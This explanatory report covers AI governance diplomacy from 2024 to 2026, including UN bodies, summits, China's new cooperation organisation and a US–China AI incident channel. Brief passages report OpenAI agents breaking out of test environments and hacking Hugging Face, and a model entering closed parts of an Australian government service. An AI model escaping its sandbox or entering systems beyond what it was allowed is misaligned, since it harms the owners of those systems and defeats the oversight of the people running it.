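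In February 2026 the United States objected to the panel's creation and asked for a recorded vote on its members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that a vote had been held, according to the United Nations. The same month, at a summit in New Delhi, Kratsios complained that forums such as the dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

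The Trump administration had explained its distrust in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* quotes the plan's objection to "burdensome regulations" and reports the administration's concern that the Chinese Communist Party was gaining influence over international efforts to govern AI. The administration preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology, but its opposition to the UN bodies made it easier for China to present itself as their defender.

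Some American analysts regard China's enthusiasm for the UN as a bid for power. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Chinese diplomats as being on an "offensive". Just Security, an American law and policy forum, wrote that China had come to present itself as a champion of multilateralism "in direct opposition to U.S. export controls". These motives are plausible, and Beijing gives up little by supporting the panel, since the experts cannot compel any country or company to do anything.

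The panel can still give every government the same evidence. As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The Security Council in September 2026

That incident was part of the background when the Security Council met on 23 September 2026. France, which held the Council's presidency, had called the meeting. It was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

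The Western permanent members disagreed with one another. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and build a global system for governing AI. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two and a half years earlier, an American ambassador had urged the world from the Assembly to "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments must ensure AI was safe and companies were transparent.

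Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a Xinhua report in Chinese, also gives the Chinese and Russian positions. Fu called for unity and for equal weight on development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to keep control of AI but said each state should decide its own controls. France was therefore closer to China than to the United States on whether the UN should lead, though this does not mean France and China wanted the same rules.

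The invited speakers offered more concrete ideas. Bengio, now co-chair of the UN panel, proposed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for sharing threats. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that governments begin with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and then build ways to check one another's compliance.

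Pakistan objected that measures taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interpreted this as criticism of American chip controls or of rules favouring a few leading models. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the Council a practical argument for open models. His team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

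The meeting was a briefing, a format for speeches rather than binding decisions. The United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto a binding resolution. Kratsios's speech makes American consent to global rules look unlikely.

The secretary-general, António Guterres, pressed the case again in the Council on 24 November, calling for common baselines for frontier AI and shared methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same debate, Fu again called the UN the main channel for governing technology. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he also warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers. China was still combining support for the UN with arguments against export controls.

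### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Unlike the two 2024 resolutions, the organisation is based on a treaty, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy.

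According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the organisation aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi called it an answer to the Global South (the developing world). His most specific offer at the launch was 5,000 training places over five years, mainly for developing countries. This capacity-building continues the work of resolution 78/311. Fu presented that resolution on behalf of 18 countries, at least seven of which became founding members of the organisation.

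More than 140 countries, however, had sponsored the resolution in 2024, about five times as many as founded the organisation. Some of the others may join later, but signing a treaty to enter a body based in Shanghai is a larger step than endorsing a text with no obligations.

The organisation also fits awkwardly with China's insistence on working through the UN. In 2024 Fu warned that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody, the South China Morning Post reported. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the new body as a way to shape global governance outside the UN system. Its founding agreement commits it to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Even so, China now has a forum headquartered in China, and neither the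 United States nor its main allies are members.

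## The Paris summit of February 2025 and the return of US–China talks

France hosted the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron and Xi had already issued a joint declaration on AI on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to France. When US officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva eight days later, they had ruled out any joint statement.

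The French–Chinese declaration has ten parts and promotes "secure, reliable, and trustworthy AI", according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024). Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports a pledge to take effective measures against AI's "potential and actual risks". Agence Europe's *France and China want to continue their cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes the presidents' wish to "promote appropriate international governance", a phrase that does not specify who would govern. Akin Gump's *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024) notes that China invited France to its World AI Conference that July. These promises were general and avoided the subjects on which Washington and Beijing were about to clash, above all export controls.

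### What the Paris statement says

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, where Britain had used the name AI Safety Summit, and gave much of the agenda to jobs, energy and access to AI for poorer countries. The closing text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six priorities. Safety appears in one of them, which is that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

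At the summit, nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya but not China, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories of the summit's declaration welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to the scientific panel and global dialogue that the UN had promised the previous September.

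Only one short paragraph of the statement deals directly with safety. In it the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. They described nothing else in the statement as a risk. They did not repeat the Bletchley warnings about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, or include the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by this summit.

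A note limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". A French copy from the Gendarmerie nationale, a national police force, has the same limit in a footnote. The limit explains why the signatories left out military uses, but not why they left out biological weapons, since the worry at Bletchley was about people misusing ordinary commercial models.

Like the earlier declarations, the statement was non-binding. EU governments approved it on 6 February, after extending their written procedure twice, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The wording was therefore largely settled four days before the summit opened.

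The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Business Standard (2025) gave the same count and reported that the United States and Britain had refused to sign. The number of countries later rose to 61, the figure Climate Action used. Most American allies did not follow Washington. Of the ten countries that had joined both the testing agreement at Bletchley and the Seoul Declaration, all but the United States and Britain signed in Paris.

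### Why the United States and Britain refused

The best public evidence of the American reasons is Vice-President J.D. Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February, three weeks after Trump took office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and criticised the EU's rules on technology companies.

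He then accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance. He warned other countries about cheap, subsidised technology, such as security cameras and 5G equipment, from these governments. He said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but Chinese companies are leading exporters of both products.

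Vance's two complaints were more about the direction of the diplomacy, in which European governments favoured rules and China was a welcome partner, than about the Paris statement itself. Its signatories did not regulate anything, and one of their priorities was to make innovation thrive.

Britain gave different reasons. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The office of the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, denied that Britain was following the United States.

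Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said the refusal could undercut the credibility Britain had built on safe AI. A Labour MP quoted in the British press thought the country had little choice but to follow Washington.

Britain's complaint about clarity is weak, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain itself had organised, was no more practical. Its complaint about national security is better founded, given how much the Paris signatories had dropped. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The change is consistent with the official explanation, but it would also have suited a government that wanted to please an American administration impatient with talk of safety.

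### What China did in Paris

Xi sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, a much more senior official than the vice-minister who had gone to Bletchley. Zhang said that China was willing to work with other countries to develop AI, protect security and share the benefits.

At a side event, Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Unlike those government bodies, the association was a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Later in 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that it had so far mainly represented China in international discussions. The association gave foreign institutes a contact in China, but it could not require Chinese companies to submit their models for testing.

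China signed the Paris statement and the United States and Britain did not, but this is poor evidence that China cared more about AI safety. The statement said very little about severe risks, and it contained much that Beijing already wanted, including support for open models, capacity-building and the UN's work on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the company leaders most vocal about severe risks, called the summit a missed opportunity.

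In Seoul nine months earlier, Britain and the United States had signed the ministers' statement and China had not. In Paris, China signed a weaker text that Britain and the United States refused to sign. Both Western governments had changed hands between the two summits, which may explain part of the reversal, while China's had not. The refusals do not show that Britain and the United States were more concerned about safety. Britain did complain that something was missing from the text, but Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

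### From Paris to New Delhi

The Trump administration turned Vance's warning into policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It directed the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in international bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence" on AI governance.

In February 2026, India hosted the next summit in New Delhi, where the United States, China, Britain and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration. Like the Paris statement, it was voluntary. The American endorsement suggests that China's signature alone did not keep the United States from signing in Paris.

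### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi had begun to deal with AI directly by the time they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably starting within four to eight weeks, and Trump mentioned "guardrails". *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations from the research group IAPS, reports both remarks and calls a simple but formal system of incident warnings "relatively achievable".

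Trade officials from the two countries next discussed AI in the days before Xi's visit to Washington in September, during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel. Officials from the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, although some reports described the September talks as the first.

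In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary dated 25 September, the day Xi left, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same points, so the two accounts matched far more closely than those from Geneva.

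This time they differed mainly over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Chinese statements kept the old term. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so taken literally, the channel would not cover today's models. But Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the difference is probably one of vocabulary.

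The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson repeated that Beijing was willing to continue the AI dialogue, according to the headline of Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

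### What the incident channel leaves undefined

Bessent described the American plans in more detail in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he wanted rapid warnings of serious incidents, and a dialogue on how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that China's public summary did not include those topics. Neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what the other side should do after a warning.

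Two recent accidents show why the threshold for reporting incidents matters. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered closed parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. In July, the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. Bessent spoke of each government reporting serious incidents involving its own models, and both of these involved American models. But neither had a Chinese target, and it is unclear from the public terms whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about them.

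Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argued that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an AI agent breaks into a Chinese network by accident, a phone call from Washington will help only if officials in Beijing have reason to believe the explanation.

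France meanwhile tried to address the same problem with a wider group. On 9 November, six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, did not sign, so any warnings between them would go through their own channel.

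The dialogue probably did not hold a separate session in November. The governments had announced no date by 17 November, and neither appears to have reported a session by early December. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Korea Times had suggested in September that this meeting was the promised "next exchange". If so, the governments kept to their timetable, but only because the presidents' conversation counted as a round of talks.

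### Shenzhen and the limits of trust

The main news on AI from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he spoke more narrowly of "major military actions". The first phrase could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an operation.

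Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", much as China had been saying since 2023. Bessent's version goes well beyond the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. However, both governments published the Lima wording, whereas Bessent is the only source for the broader agreement.

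Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump, as China had still gone to Bletchley after the tightening of October 2023. New controls have not kept China away from meetings, but they give Chinese officials a reason to spend the dialogue on chips, as they did in Geneva.

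Accusations of copying are a more direct problem for the incident channel. American companies say that Chinese developers use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. A useful warning might have to explain what a model did and how it got past its safeguards, and a government that suspects the other side of stealing technology will hesitate to share that. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested that the two countries begin by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even this.

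Bessent said that keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.
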